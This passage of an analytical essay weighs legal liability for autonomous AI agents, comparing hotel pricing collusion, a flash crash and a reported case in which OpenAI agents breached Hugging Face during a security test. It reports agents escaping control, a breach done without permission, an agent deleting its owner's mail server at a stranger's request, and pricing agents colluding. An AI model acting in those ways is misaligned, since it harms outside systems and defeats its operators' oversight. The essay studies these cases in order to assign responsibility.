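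LASST may lose before a court considers any of this. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that the group does not claim to have been hacked itself. It wants an order to keep OpenAI's technology out of other people's computers, and it claims a right to sue under the state's unfair competition law. Private claimants under that law must normally show they have lost money or property. Hugging Face could show this more easily, but it has indicated it will not take legal action.

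Public authorities do not have this difficulty. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, reports that California has filed its own civil suit. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested risky models in an unsafe environment, ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety measures. It also says that the company admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but made only 27 public. These allegations concern decisions by people at OpenAI, so the state may not have to prove anything about the agents' intent.

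Alabama's attorney general has also subpoenaed OpenAI under consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report a Senate inquiry led by Josh Hawley. No court is known to have ruled on who is liable for the breach.

The table compares the cases on the features that help with pricing.

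| | The two hotels | Flash crash | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Competitive price, which experts must estimate | Price a few minutes earlier | Whether the system's owner gave permission |
| Harm in money | Yes | Yes, but hard to trace to one firm | Partly |
| Responsible firms | Two hotels, their suppliers and developers | Many trading firms | One |
| Repetition | Every night | None | Several days, after earlier warnings |
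| Records | Prices and logs | Trading records | Messages and transcripts |
| Existing law | Allows tacit collusion | Allows fast trading, forbids spoofing | Forbids unauthorised access |

Permission is a simpler benchmark than the competitive price because it does not depend on an economic model. This makes the Hugging Face case easier than pricing, as do the number of firms and the existing law.

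### Agents with different owners

Attribution becomes difficult again if the agents belong to different firms. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2025 report by Hammond and co-authors for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which sorts failures between agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but get in each other's way, conflict when different goals stop them from cooperating, and collude when they cooperate in a way that people do not want.

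Pricing illustrates only one kind of failure, collusion, and remedies for collusion can make other kinds worse. A regulator might want the hotels' agents to know less about each other to keep the hotels from colluding, but the heating and cooling controllers described in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* need to share more information. They waste energy because each keeps reacting to the others. The paper cites simulations in which such uncoordinated control caused 25 to 45 per cent of energy waste and faults.

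The same paper's claim that a failure spreading through well-behaved agents has no proximate cause seems too strong. If a warehouse's agent carelessly reports the wrong stock of a medicine, a wholesaler's agent relies on the figure, and a clinic's agent then cancels an order the clinic needs, the chain started with the warehouse's carelessness. Courts have long dealt with harm that passes through several innocent parties. The harder problem is proving what happened when one of the firms has kept no records.

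A harm with no first mistake, like the hotels' price, is a better example for the claim. Burgess writes that a chain of responsibility among many agents may have no unique end. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) adds that nobody manufactures the combination of agents, so a rule that depends on finding a faulty maker applies to nobody. The paper makes this point about the presumption of fault in the EU's AI Liability Directive, which never became law, but ordinary product liability has the same weakness.

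Methods of dividing blame also work less well for more capable agents. The Shapley value divides blame clearly in the hotel case because it is easy to calculate how much harm would occur without each agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* notes that such methods assume agents with cooperative aims and known rewards. The calculation becomes unreliable when an agent changes its strategy or hides what it did.

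Another difference is that one agent that refuses to cooperate can protect buyers in a market by undercutting the rest, while one badly secured agent can endanger a whole network of agents that trust one another's data. A competition authority can often concentrate on the largest firms, but the paper argues that security rules that bind only the major firms will not be enough. A firm that pays for better monitoring also receives only part of the benefit, as Hotel A would if it paid 50,000 for a test that mainly protected guests.

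Responsibility can be spread across several parties even when only one agent is involved. In the best-known case in *Agents of Chaos*, an agent deleted its owner's mail server at the request of someone else, who wanted it to keep a secret. Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lies with that person, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of the software framework or the model's provider. The case supports their view that responsibility is unclear, but it does not show that interaction between agents is the reason, because it involved one agent and a few people. A court could start with the person who made the request.

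In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider groups of agents that can do together what none could do alone. They note that corporate law holds a company liable as a single entity, rather than its individual employees, and they suggest similar structures for groups of agents.

The comparison with a company is limited, because a company's founders register it, give it money and appoint directors, while the hotels' agents are a group only because they respond to each other's prices. If a court treated the agents as one entity, that entity would own nothing, and the guests would still have to sue the hotels. Treating agents as one entity is more promising in a marketplace that firms choose to join, because its operator could collect a deposit from each member and use it to pay for harm that nobody can trace to a particular member.

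Tomašev and colleagues also recommend insurance, with premiums that reflect each agent's risk. This would suit pricing agents well. If hotels had to repay the overcharge and one in ten pairs of agents coordinated, an insurer would expect to pay about 93,000 a year for each hotel. If a test led hotels to replace nine in ten of the coordinating agents with ones that compete, the figure would fall to about 9,300. The insurer could then offer a discount larger than the 50,000 cost of the test. But an insurer of general-purpose agents has no comparable record of losses to use in setting premiums.

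Leibo and colleagues suggest that when an agent has no known owner, a court could seize its funds or "arrest" its software, much as maritime law treats ships. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim, even if the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. But as Idowu and colleagues observe, a developer can copy or slightly change a sanctioned agent at almost no cost and put it back to work. Seizing the funds therefore seems more useful than seizing the software.

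Idowu and colleagues adapt five measures against human collusion to AI agents: sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design and governance. Leniency works well against human cartels. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing a European cartel it belonged to. A platform could likewise reward the first agent that reports a collusive pattern.

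However, a Q-learning agent at one of the hotels has only a table of profit estimates, so unlike a cartel member, it does not know that there is something to confess. The proposal makes more sense for language models that send each other messages. OpenAI's agents began exchanging messages on 8 July and attacked Hugging Face on 11 July. A report from any one of them between those dates could have given staff time to stop the rest.

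### Is pricing a good model?

The argument for using pricing as a model is that it lacks the features that usually make responsibility easy to assign. Nobody gave a harmful order, no component failed, and the agents never exchanged a message. A liability rule that dealt fairly with the two hotels would therefore have passed a demanding test. Economists can also repeat the experiment thousands of times and measure the result.

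At least two lessons carry over to more capable agents. First, managers learn more as time passes, so a firm that knew nothing when it started an agent may be responsible for leaving it on after a warning. This applies at least as well to OpenAI's alerts as to Manager A's test results. Second, a company that fears lawsuits has an incentive not to look for problems and may investigate its agents less thoroughly. Wijk and colleagues say that, while editing their report, they considered whether it might discourage AI developers from inviting outside investigators in future.

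The argument against generalising from algorithmic pricing is that pricing is difficult mainly because the harm it causes is legal when people cause it, whereas people are already prohibited from breaking into Hugging Face or deleting a stranger's mail server. Generalising from pricing might therefore lead someone to overestimate the gap that autonomous agents leave in the law. In many cases an existing prohibition already covers what the agent did, and the dispute is about who knew what.

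California's ban on the autonomy defence could matter a great deal in a hacking case, where the act is illegal and the operator might otherwise blame its agents. If the two hotels were in California, the ban would also stop them from blaming their agents, but the guests would still have to show that charging 130 was unlawful.

Pricing is therefore a better model for harms that arise when lawful acts combine. The flash crash was one such harm, and more capable agents could cause others. For example, personal assistants from fifty firms might each check a clinic's website for cancelled appointments every few seconds. Each is allowed to read the page, but together they could overload the site and stop patients from booking. As with the hotels, no firm would have planned the result, and each could say that its own agent made little difference. A court could not make the firms return a profit,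 because they would have gained almost nothing, but it could still ask which of them kept their agents running after the clinic complained.
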